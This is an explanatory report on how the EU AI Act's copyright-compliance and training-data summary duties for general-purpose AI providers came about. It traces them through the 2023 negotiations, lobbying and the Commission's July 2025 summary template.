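# Copyright and training-data transparency in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

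## EU copyright rules on text and data mining, and how the AI Act was negotiated

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It puts two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Providers are the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train each model. Neither duty appeared in the bill that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added them in the negotiations of 2023. Both duties build on the Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets out when someone may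 copy protected works to analyse them by machine.

### Why training involves copying

A developer trains a language model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of a text well. Nearly every step in collecting and processing the texts for this makes a copy. A program called a crawler downloads web pages to the developer's computers. The developer stores the pages, removes menus, advertisements and duplicates, converts the rest into numbered fragments (tokens) and feeds these into the training run in batches.

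EU law defines copying broadly. A 2001 directive gives authors and other rightsholders control over any reproduction of their work, in whole or in part, even a temporary one. Recital 8 of the Copyright Directive gives normalising data during mining as an example of when copying can occur. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the articles but create no duties on their own.) Anyone may mine mere facts, and an older exception covers some temporary copies made as part of a technical process, but it does not obviously cover a training set kept on a company's servers for months.

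Independent scholars conclude in the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) that mining protected content usually means reproducing it. Some of the signatories dislike this result and wish the EU had never counted fleeting technical copies as reproductions. Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes rulings to the EU's Court of Justice, also found that training a large language model involves acts of reproduction (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The opinion came in the first case on generative AI to reach that court, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google.

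According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google argues in the case that its Gemini chatbot stores no copies of articles and generates new text from probabilities. This argument addresses only the finished model. For the copies a developer makes while collecting and preparing the data, Google relies on the exceptions.

### Articles 3 and 4 of the Copyright Directive

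Each of these copies needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. The Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/790*. The rules were therefore barely two years old when the argument about chatbots began.

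Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions (universities, libraries, museums, archives) to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, stored securely, to check their results later. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts the exception unenforceable. Rightsholders may take only the measures needed to protect the security of their own servers. A university may work with a company and use its tools, but a body does not count as a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

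Article 4, a late addition to the directive proposed by the Dutch delegation, allows anyone to mine. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* interprets it as covering mining for any purpose, commercial or not. The miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The miner must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have opted out by expressly reserving the right to mine it.

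Lawful access covers subscriptions, open licences and anything the rightsholder has put online for free, but not everything a crawler can reach. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises Szpunar's view that developers may not gather data from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large collections of pirated books).

Article 4(3) requires rightsholders to opt out "in an appropriate manner". Under recital 18, an opt-out for content publicly available online must be machine-readable, for example through metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a simple declaration can be enough. Mining is allowed by default, so a company must ask for a licence only if the rightsholder has validly opted out.

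Recital 17 says member states should not compensate rightsholders for mining under either exception. The stated reason is that an exception "limited to entities carrying out scientific research" does minimal harm, which fits Article 4 poorly because that exception is not limited to research. The opt-out is therefore the only source of bargaining power in the directive for rightsholders outside the research field.

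Both articles cover only copying and data extraction. They do not permit publishing the mined works, and the European Copyright Society's scholars hold that the articles do not cover what a model later generates.

### A newspaper with an opt-out

A newspaper publisher might make its articles free to read online but not want AI companies to train on them. It could add a clause to the site's terms and conditions and put instructions to AI crawlers in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. This example assumes that these steps count as a valid reservation.

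A university linguist can still copy the whole archive to study how political language has changed, because the publisher's clause has no effect on Article 3. A bank that wants to mine the same archive for market signals, or a company that wants to train a chatbot on it, needs a licence because Article 4 no longer covers these uses. If the newspaper later moves its articles behind a paywall, the linguist will need a subscription too, since Article 3 also requires lawful access.

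Some cases are less clear. The company may have copied the archive a month before the opt-out was posted, or found the same articles on a partner site that carries no reservation. The European Copyright Society lists both the timing and the location of an opt-out among the questions EU law has yet to answer. The company may also have used a dataset that a non-profit put together for research. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, apparently paid the German non-profit LAION to produce such a dataset, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, an analysis from spring 2023. The society's scholars worry that commercial developers could use this route to escape the stricter conditions of Article 4.

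A robots.txt file does not block crawlers, so it works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. If a company ignores the opt-out, the publisher would struggle to find out. Its server logs record which crawlers visited, under whatever names the crawlers gave, but not what happened to a page after the download. If the company got the article from somewhere else, the logs contain no trace of that. Only the training data itself would settle the matter, and the company holds it. As Kochetkov (2026) writes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, rightsholders "have no independent means of inspecting a training corpus".

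Asking a chatbot about an article does little to show whether the model was trained on it. Like Company, the publisher in the Google case, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the company's main example, a summary that Gemini produced of a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. The summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and reported critics' objections. None of this was in the article. Such output is poor evidence either way, because a model can generate plausible details about a dolphin pool whether or not the article was in its training data.

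Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Like Company's articles were used to train Gemini. Partly for that reason, he advised the judges to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and reject them. He addressed them anyway, and the dispute over whether Article 4 covers generative AI remains unresolved. His opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Like Company relies on a special right for press publishers rather than copyright proper, but Articles 3 and 4 apply to both, and the problem of proof is the same.

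Because LAION published its dataset, the company Spawning could build a website, Have I Been Trained, where artists can look up their images and opt out. By late April 2023, by Spawning's count, users had removed more than a billion artworks from the training set for the next version of Stable Diffusion. When a developer keeps its data private, rightsholders can still opt out, but they cannot search the data for their work or check whether opting out made any difference. The 2023 drafts of the AI Act were meant to close this gap.

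### From the Commission's proposal to the trilogues

An EU law of this type starts with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of member states' governments then amend it separately. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must formally adopt.

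The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft classified AI systems by their intended use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. These requirements covered the quality of training data but not its copyright status. The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022, which included provisions on general-purpose AI but also did not address copyrighted training data.

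OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. The Council's text was already finished, but Parliament's committees were still working on theirs, which goes a long way to explain why the first copyright rule came from Parliament. Within a few months, makers of image generators faced lawsuits in the United States and Britain, and imitations of singers' voices were alarming the music industry. According to a spring 2023 analysis from Wolters Kluwer, generative AI had disrupted the legislative process and forced lawmakers to rethink who should be responsible for what. Parliament quickly added to its draft a duty to disclose the use of copyrighted training data, though the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not considered any such duty.

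The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers the first three trilogues and the plan for the last two. The Council's chair sent this note to the member states' ambassadors on 17 October 2023.

| Trilogue (2023) | Main business |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Held right after Parliament's plenary vote on its position. The three institutions set out their priorities and gave their staff a broad mandate to work on the whole text. |
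| 18 July | Agreement on some less controversial parts and on most of the chapter supporting innovation. |
| 2 and 3 October | Agreement on further uncontroversial parts. Talks on which systems count as high-risk ended without a result. |
| 24 October | High-risk systems again. Foundation models and general-purpose AI were on the agenda for political guidance, with outlines of a compromise but no drafted text. |
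| 6 to 8 December | Political deal on the whole Act. |

"Foundation model" was Parliament's term in 2023 for a model trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. The final Act replaced it with "general-purpose AI model". As the table shows, the negotiators left the rules on these models until late. In mid-October they still planned to draft the actual provisions between the fourth and fifth trilogues.

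The trilogue documents set out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and a possible compromise in parallel columns. The Commission and Council columns were empty on copyrighted training data, so Parliament was asking for something new and the Council had no position of its own to bargain with.

### Who took part

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament as rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through committee and then negotiate it. The member state holding the rotating Presidency negotiates for the Council. Sweden held the Presidency at the first trilogue and Spain held it from July to December 2023, so Spain handled the other four. It could not strike a deal on its own authority. Before each round it asked the member states' ambassadors how far it could move, and it needed a revised mandate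 to go further.

Organisations representing authors, performers, publishers, record labels and other rightsholders, whose interests overlap only in part, lobbied both sides. In spring 2023, a joint call from authors and performers asked for safeguards around generative AI in the Act. Demands in that period also included transparency about copyrighted works in datasets, and publishers too wanted to know what AI companies had used. Who would receive the money from a licence was a separate question. The writers Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow warned that large companies would make artists sign away their "training rights" for little pay, and an opt-out does not prevent that. By January 2025, the European Copyright Society was reporting that publishers and producers who wanted to license those rights to technology companies were sending authors and performers new kinds of contracts.

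AI companies had an interest in keeping the Article 4 exception broad and disclosure requirements light. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) argues for the opt-out because it spares developers from having to license every piece of content, while creators can still withdraw their works and sue over what a model generates. Biga also wants clear, standardised machine-readable reservations, because developers also face legal risk when they cannot tell whether an opt-out is valid. The brief acknowledges that easier access to data leaves less for the people who own it.

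Open-knowledge groups took a position that neither camp fully shared. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and wider rights to use works, defended the opt-out in 2023 as a fair balance between rightsholders and developers. It also called for a "robust general transparency requirement", arguing that creators must know whether and how developers use their works before they can decide whether to opt out. Disclosure therefore had support both from people who wanted AI companies to pay for training data and from people who accepted copying unless rightsholders opted out.

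Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, takes a similar position. Its *Key Issues* (2026), submitted to a Commission consultation in October 2026, complains that there is still no agreed standard for opting out and that crawlers do not respect robots.txt. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs.

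## Parliament's rule on disclosing copyrighted training data, April to June 2023

Parliament added its copyright clause late. By mid-March 2023 its members (MEPs) had a draft Article 28b that required general-purpose AI systems to operate safely and respect fundamental rights. At the end of April, Tech Monitor reported that MEPs had drafted the copyright provision only in the previous two weeks, after Microsoft, Google and Salesforce announced they were building generative AI into their products.

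### From a proposed ban to a required summary

Parliament's political groups agreed on a common text on 27 April. According to Reuters' *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, some committee members had first proposed a complete ban on training generative models with copyrighted material, then settled on disclosure instead. The story relies on one unnamed source and does not identify the members, so the seriousness of the proposal is hard to judge. Taken literally, the ban would have covered even works that a developer had licensed. It would also have overridden the Copyright Directive's exception for commercial text and data mining, which a disclosure duty left intact. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023) that the Commission was not planning to revise that directive.

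Writing for Wolters Kluwer on 9 May, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais analysed a leaked draft of the deal. Article 28b(5a) of the draft required providers of generative AI models to publish "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". A single vague sentence about books and web pages might have met this requirement.

Two days later the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees approved Parliament's draft position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The clause was now Article 28b(4)(c), and the summary had to be "sufficiently detailed". The full Parliament adopted the clause on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its substance was unchanged, but the official text contains a new drafting error, "Union or national or Union legislation on copyright".

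The large majority is weak evidence that MEPs supported the clause itself, because they were voting on hundreds of amendments to the whole Act and the April deal had committed the groups in advance. A parliamentary official told EURACTIV (*MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*) that every group would have to support the compromise and could not table alternatives. The one partial exception concerned biometric identification.

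### What the adopted clause required

The text adopted by the European Parliament (2023) gave every provider of a foundation model general duties on matters such as risk, data governance and technical documentation. Paragraph 4 also required providers of generative AI to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish the copyright summary.

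Paragraph 4 applied to developers whose foundation models were used in systems specifically intended to generate content such as text, images, audio or video, and to companies that specialised a foundation model into a generative system. A start-up that adapted Meta's LLaMA model into a legal chatbot would also have had to publish a summary. The clause did not specify whether the summary had to cover only the data the start-up had added or also Meta's original training data, which the start-up might never have seen. Models released under open-source licences were not exempt, and providers had to comply before putting a model on the market.

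Providers had to document and summarise only their use of protected works, so material in the public domain fell outside the clause. A separate duty to register foundation models in an EU database was broader in this respect. The committees' version of 9 May, in the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), included a description of a model's data sources in the information to be registered, whatever their copyright status.

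The disclosure duty applied "without prejudice" to copyright law, which kept the two sets of rules separate. A developer who had ignored an opt-out would still have infringed copyright after publishing a perfect summary, and one who published nothing would have broken the AI Act even if all its copying was lawful. The clause did not require anyone to buy a licence or settle whether the mining exceptions cover generative AI.

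Freshfields' lawyers pointed out that the EU has no copyright register and that national laws differ, so deciding whether an item is protected takes legal analysis and sometimes a lawsuit. They also found it unclear how much detail a provider's summary needed, how often the provider had to update it, and how the duty fitted with trade secret protection. A provider that misjudged its obligations risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

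How much detail is sufficient depends on the summary's purpose, which commentators disagreed about. Quintais thought the clause was mainly meant to help rightsholders opt out, while Freshfields thought it was meant to let them act against unlawful use. An illustrator who wants to opt out needs to know which image collections a developer uses, but to demand payment or go to court, she needs evidence about particular pictures.

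### The duty to prevent illegal output

The companion duty, Article 28b(4)(b), required the same providers to train their models with "adequate safeguards" against generating content that breaks EU law. The safeguards had to reflect the state of the art and respect freedom of expression. The duty would have covered output that infringes copyright, though it was not specific to copyright.

Generative models can reproduce works from their training data, though Quintais described this as rare. Even the plaintiffs in an American class action over Stable Diffusion conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any specific training image. Outputs that merely resemble a protected work are probably more common, and substantial similarity is enough to infringe under many national laws.

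Quintais thought providers might respond with filters, which can also block lawful quotation, criticism and parody. EU law protects such uses on content-sharing platforms, but those protections probably do not apply directly to AI models. He therefore wanted the Act's recitals to make clear that the safeguards must respect these uses. Creative Commons had the same worry. Its response on the day of the plenary vote, *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act*, warned against a "backdoor expansion of copyright law" and asked lawmakers to deal with the subject separately, if at all.

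### What authors and performers had asked for

Authors and performers wanted much more than a summary. On 19 April, eight days before the deal, the Authors' Rights Initiative published *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), a joint statement addressed to all three EU institutions. About forty German associations and trade unions representing more than 140,000 people signed it, according to Reuters' *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns* (2023).

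The signatories were responding to the March draft and did not comment on the new clause. They had nevertheless already rejected disclosure as a sufficient answer. "Merely being transparent" about the use of copyrighted works, they argued, would not stop companies from extracting value from them illegitimately. They wanted a provider of generative AI to demonstrate

- how it had collected its training data;
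- how it had checked whether rightsholders had opted out;
- that it had used no data covered by an opt-out;
- that it had not obtained such data from third parties, including research organisations;
- that it had compensated everyone whose protected work it had used without consent.

A provider would have needed the rightsholders' consent before launching its service unless it could show a legitimate ground for using their protected works. The signatories also demanded that providers be liable for everything their models generate and that no company run both a foundation model and a search engine or social network.

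They doubted that the opt-out worked. They wrote that nobody knew how to express one validly, citing the German justice ministry, which had answered in January 2023 that the technical design was "left to practice". Many crawlers ignored opt-outs. Opt-outs also do not bind research organisations, and companies could get the same material from them, which supposedly made the right to opt out pointless.

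The argument about research organisations is overstated. Their exception covers copying for scientific research, but a company that copies the resulting dataset for a commercial product still needs its own legal basis. Quintais thought it more likely than not that the mining for Stable Diffusion fell at least partly under Article 4, under which opt-outs apply, even though a German non-profit had produced the dataset. The complaint about technical standards was stronger, and Parliament's clause did not address it.

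Parliament adopted very little of what the signatories had asked for. The Authors' Rights Initiative had wanted "full transparency" about all protected material, but Parliament required providers to publish only a summary of it. Providers did not have to prove a legal basis, show that they had respected opt-outs, or pay anyone. The Initiative had also wanted the data-governance rules to cover whether a developer had obtained its data lawfully. The adopted rules required developers to examine their sources for suitability and possible bias, but did not explicitly require them to check that the data had been collected lawfully.

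GESAC, which represents European authors' societies, was more satisfied and welcomed the clause in its press release on the committee vote, *AI Act* (2023). It said creators need transparency "to see if their protected works are used without authorisation", and asked for a "clear and effective obligation" in the final law. Authors' societies license works and collect royalties for their members, so information about who has used a work is more useful to them than to an individual author with no means to pursue a claim.

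In FERA's undated *Joint statement from authors’ and performers’ organisations on Artificial Intelligence*, six European federations of writers, composers, directors, actors and musicians demanded "maximum transparency" and consent for any use of their members' work. But most of their specific objections concerned the duty to label AI-generated content. The Council wanted to relax that duty for evidently artistic or satirical works, and the federations feared that others would exploit the exception at performers' expense.

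### The dispute over an itemised list

Quintais called the leaked clause "impossible to comply with". His detailed argument was narrower. A provider could not list all or most of the copyrighted works in its training data and identify who owned the rights, for four reasons:

- Copyright has a low threshold of originality, so it protects an enormous number of ordinary photographs, blog posts and other everyday material.
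- Protection arises without registration, which means that no complete list of protected works exists to check against.
- Copyright is national, and the same work can have different owners in different countries.
- The available data about who owns what is poor, and the files themselves often do not help.

More money or engineering would not remove most of these obstacles, but they matter only if the clause required a complete list of copyrighted works. A "summary" is not normally a complete list, and a provider could name its main sources without working out who owned each item in them. The words "sufficiently detailed" did not settle whether naming the main sources would be enough.

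Even a short summary raised one of the same difficulties. The clause applied only to protected works, so a provider would first have had to separate them from everything else. *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, a later Kluwer Copyright Blog post on the final Act, called it unworkable to apply different transparency standards to protected and public-domain material. The negotiators eventually avoided the problem by extending the summary to all training content.

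As an alternative, Quintais suggested requiring providers to make good-faith or best efforts to document how they deal with copyrighted training data. Providers could actually have met this duty, but it would have been harder to enforce because a regulator would have had to judge a provider's effort as well as the published result. Quintais also wanted lawmakers to give providers incentives to work with rightsholders on common opt-out standards.

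Quintais did not dispute the need for disclosure. He considered it a clear shortcoming of Article 4 that opt-outs depended on public datasets, and cited COMMUNIA's call for transparency in support. A newspaper can put an opt-out on its own website without seeing a developer's data, but an illustrator whose pictures circulate on other people's websites does not control those sites' robots.txt files and may only discover a copy by searching the dataset.

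Creative Commons offered a compromise in June. It supported the summary as a help to rightsholders who want to opt out, but did not think developers should have to "literally list out every item". Developers could instead name the datasets they had used, such as LAION-5B or Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and rightsholders could search those for their works. This is a sensible answer to Quintais's objection for datasets that anyone can search. It helps much less with material that a company has collected with its own crawler or bought privately, because rightsholders can't search a private dataset even if they know its name.

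### How far providers were from compliance in June 2023

One day after the plenary vote, Stanford University researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which compared current practice with Parliament's draft. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from the draft and selected the 12 they could assess from public information. They graded 10 major providers from 0 to 4 on each of the 12, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors scored every provider independently and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The whole team then settled the final scores in discussion.

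BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) also reported scores of 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below a quarter of the maximum.

Providers complied least with the requirement to disclose copyrighted training data. Few published anything about the copyright status of their data, and scores of 0 or 1 were common. OpenAI declined in its GPT-4 report to describe how it had built its dataset, citing competition and safety.

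The results for open models suggest that providers scored low because nobody had made them comply, rather than because they were unable to. EleutherAI, which released its GPT-NeoX model openly, received 19 of 20 points on the five data and computing requirements combined, so it lost at most one point on copyrighted data. It had therefore already published what the researchers considered good information on the subject. They concluded that compliance with the 12 requirements was feasible, and calculated that a provider matching the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement would reach 42 points.

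This does not show that EleutherAI would have satisfied a regulator. Bommasani and colleagues had to write their own scoring rules because the draft did not define compliance, and they stressed that they were not offering a legal interpretation. The draft was not yet law, so a low score did not mean a company had broken any rule. The researchers later added a note that the results describe only June 2023. In the months after publication, they worked extensively with EU legislators on the Act, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

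The researchers also suggested why companies with closed models disclosed less about their data. Those models often power a company's main products, so details of the training data may be a competitive advantage, and copyrighted material in it may be a legal liability. Such a company has good reason to publish as little as the law allows, so both sides had money at stake in the meaning of "sufficiently detailed".

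## The public summary of training content: from Parliament's text to Article 53(1)(d)

Parliament entered the trilogues with a text that required only providers of generative AI to publish a summary of the copyrighted data they used for training. The text did not specify who would decide how detailed the summary should be. In a note of 17 October to ambassadors, the Spanish Presidency proposed that every provider of a foundation model publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", whether or not that content was copyrighted (Council of the EU, 2023). A new EU office would supply a template so that all providers applied the duty in the same way.

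Six weeks later the Presidency had turned the outline into legal text. Its draft of 28 November, in another note from the Council of the European Union, replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and assigns the template to the AI Office, the Commission body that would supervise these models. The clause reappears word for word in the draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, and in the final Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows no amendment to it as of July 2026.

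| Text | What the summary covers | Who publishes it | Who decides the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 14 June 2023 | Use of copyrighted training data | Providers of generative AI | Nobody |
| Presidency, 17 October | Content used for training | All providers of foundation models | An EU office, through a template |
| Presidency, 28 November | Same | All providers of general-purpose AI models | The AI Office, through a template, with codes of practice on the level of detail |
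| Compromise draft, 6 December | Same | Same | Same, plus a recital from Parliament |
| Final Act, 2024 | Same | Same | AI Office template, plus a longer recital |

The Presidency justified its proposal by the need to enforce copyright, which does not explain why the summary should cover material outside copyright. COMMUNIA gave two better reasons for covering it: developers would no longer have to work out which of their data is protected by copyright, and the public has other uses for the information. The Commission later named some of these uses, including data protection and academic research.

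Extending the duty to all general-purpose models changed less than it seems to, because large generative models are the typical example of a general-purpose model. It also relieved some companies of the duty. For example, under the final Act, a start-up that adapts another company's model into a legal chatbot must publish a summary only if it changes the model so much that it becomes the provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary then covers only the data the start-up added.

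The November and December drafts also listed the summary's level of detail among the subjects for codes of practice, which AI companies can help write. In practice, the template sets the level of detail. The European Commission calls the template the "sole guidance" for these summaries, and the code of practice covers other duties.

### Lobbying over the level of detail

MLex, a regulatory news service, reported from a document it had seen that Spain was initially sceptical of Parliament's disclosure rule. The October note nevertheless kept the duty and widened it, perhaps because Spain had objected mainly to Parliament's wording, or because it saw that Parliament would not give the rule up.

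Business groups wanted developers to disclose less. Lewiatan's *EU AI Act*, an undated set of trilogue recommendations from the Polish employers' confederation, calls the summary "very difficult" to produce and "duplicative", arguing that rules on datasets, personal data and intellectual property already exist. The duplication objection is weak because copyright law restricted what developers could copy but did not require them to publish what they had copied. The objection about difficulty was stronger under Parliament's wording, which covered only training data protected by copyright.

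Lewiatan also wanted the rules on generative AI to cover only systems that disseminate information to the public, which would have excluded companies' internal tools. It also raised trade secrets, but in connection with technical documentation. The 28 November draft likewise protects trade secrets in the documentation for companies that build on a model, but its clause on the summary does not mention them.

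The day before the fourth trilogue, civil society groups used Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) to support transparency about all training data. They repeated that developers should not have to list every item, asked for lighter burdens on small and non-commercial developers, and wanted an independent body such as the AI Office to work out the process.

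In a separate article that autumn, COMMUNIA asked lawmakers to drop the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary", which it considered too vague. It wanted developers to publish a list of the websites and other sources they had copied from, along with the opt-out signals they had obeyed. COMMUNIA thought a list of individual works would not help check whether a developer had respected opt-outs or had lawful access. This argument is roughly right for a newspaper that controls its own site, but it is less convincing for an author, because a respectable website can host a pirated copy of a novel. The negotiators kept the phrase, but the 2025 template includes a partial list of websites.

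### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November, three weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in which they tried to keep binding rules on foundation models out of the Act. They argued that the risks lie in how people use AI systems, not in the technology itself. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets about their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. Authorities would be able to penalise a company only after repeated breaches. Agence Europe's account of the data sheets does not mention training content, and without rules on models in the Act, the public summary of that content would have lost its legal basis.

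Three days earlier, Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had said that moving the rules from the text to later implementing acts might break the deadlock, although this was "not the desired scenario".

On 28 November the Presidency offered a compromise that kept the duties in the law and let companies show compliance by following a code of practice. By the end of the month, it had dropped its October proposals to require vetted outside experts to test the most capable models and independent auditors to check their providers, but it had cut nothing from the summary clause.

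There were probably two reasons for this. Parliament insisted on model rules in the Act itself, and the summary was one of the easier ones to concede. The Presidency told the member states that its draft contained "only very limited obligations". Publishing a summary fits that description better than an outside audit, because it neither restricts what a company may build nor requires anyone to inspect the model.

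### From Parliament's recital to Recital 107

Once the clause was settled, negotiators continued to argue about the summary's level of detail in the recital explaining it. In the last weeks of the talks, Parliament proposed a recital under which the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers could do this by listing their main data collections, such as large public or private databases, and describing their other sources in prose. Under the proposal, the AI Office's template should be simple and let providers answer in narrative form.

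Parliament had thus limited the duty it had proposed. Paul Keller wrote on the Kluwer Copyright Blog shortly after the deal that the recital largely removed the fear of excessive detail. Keller considered a narrative report reasonable, since developers of open models already published something similar, and thought the rule was clearly aimed at large companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Keller also expected high-level descriptions to be enough for outsiders to tell whether a developer had used lawfully accessible sources. This was optimistic, because "publicly accessible web pages" could describe a pirate library as well as a newspaper's site.

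France still thought the duty went too far and reopened the subject in January 2024, just before member states voted on the deal. Reporting on France's concerns, Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* mentions the idea that payments to the cultural sector for training data need not become fully public. COMMUNIA's *Transparency is no threat to business secrets* (2024) replied that France was solving a "nonexistent problem", because listing the main data collections would not force developers to publish their recipes. The French position also worried GESAC, the federation of authors' societies, according to IMRO's *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU member states*. France dropped its opposition just before the ambassadors voted on 2 February. Foo reported for Reuters that France had first secured strict conditions on balancing transparency against business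 secrets.

The final recital, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 107 Transparency obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, makes two substantial additions to Parliament's December version. One requires "due account" to be taken of "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The other says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests "exercise and enforce their rights under Union law". A smaller edit made the summary only "generally" comprehensive. In February, Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act How Far Will EU Copyright Principles Extend* (2024) quoted a version that already contained all these changes, so they date from the weeks around France's campaign. The campaign could plausibly have influenced the trade secret wording, but the timing alone does not prove it.

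The two additions conflict, because protecting trade secrets favours publishing less, while enforcing rights requires evidence about particular works and so favours publishing more. The lawmakers left the AI Office to balance them. France continued to press the issue in its statement on the Act's adoption, which the Council of the EU published. In it, France cited a Commission declaration of 2 February that promised a template balancing business confidentiality against the exercise of copyright.

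### The template of July 2025

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply to new models. Over 430 organisations and individuals had responded to a consultation in 2024, and 111 later commented on the Commission's preliminary approach. CSPLA (2024), the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, had proposed its own template.

The form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the rough size of its training data. For text, the provider ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so the middle band alone spans a factor of 10,000. The second part covers the sources of the data, and the third covers the steps the provider took to respect opt-outs and remove illegal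 content. The required detail varies by source:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
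| Websites the provider scraped | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, types of site, and a partial list of domains |
| User data | Which of the provider's services it came from, and the type of content |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

For the domain list, a provider ranks all the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took and names the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped two million domains would have to name 200,000 of them, while a small company that scraped as many would have to name 1,000.

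The template requires less disclosure of private datasets than readers of Recital 107 might expect. The recital gives large private databases as an example of what a summary could list, but the template lets a provider leave them unnamed unless the public already knows about them.

### What a novelist would learn

Suppose a large AI company has trained a model on pages from a small fiction website that hosts the full text of a novel. Under Parliament's June text, the novelist might have read that the training data included copyrighted novels from the web. A regulator could have demanded more detail, but the clause did not clearly require the company to name any site.

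Under the December recital, the company's disclosure would have depended on how it got the page. If the page came from Common Crawl, the public web archive, the company would have been expected to name the archive as one of its main data collections, and the novelist could have searched the archive for the site. If the company had used its own crawler, a sentence about fiction websites might have been enough.

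The template gives her more information in the second case. She learns the name of the crawler and when it collected the data, and can look for the website on the domain list, though a small site may well fall outside the top 10% that the list covers. If the site is listed, she knows that the company used content from that domain, but not whether this included her book. The list also leaves out pages the company got only through Common Crawl, because it covers only what the company scraped itself or had others scrape for it.

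A copyright holder can ask an AI company about a domain that is not on its published list. The Commission recommends that companies answer such requests in good faith, but they do not have to.

### Rightsholders' complaint and the Commission's reasons

Journalists' unions thought the template required far too little disclosure. In *AI* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists accused the Commission of caving in to Big Tech at authors' expense. The federation had repeatedly asked for more detailed disclosure, and it joined other media and creative groups in criticising the template.

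The European Commission answers that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires, particularly since the recital rules out technical detail. It also wants to protect commercially sensitive information about companies' data sources and selection methods. The template therefore requires specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights. It requires very little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their own contracts.

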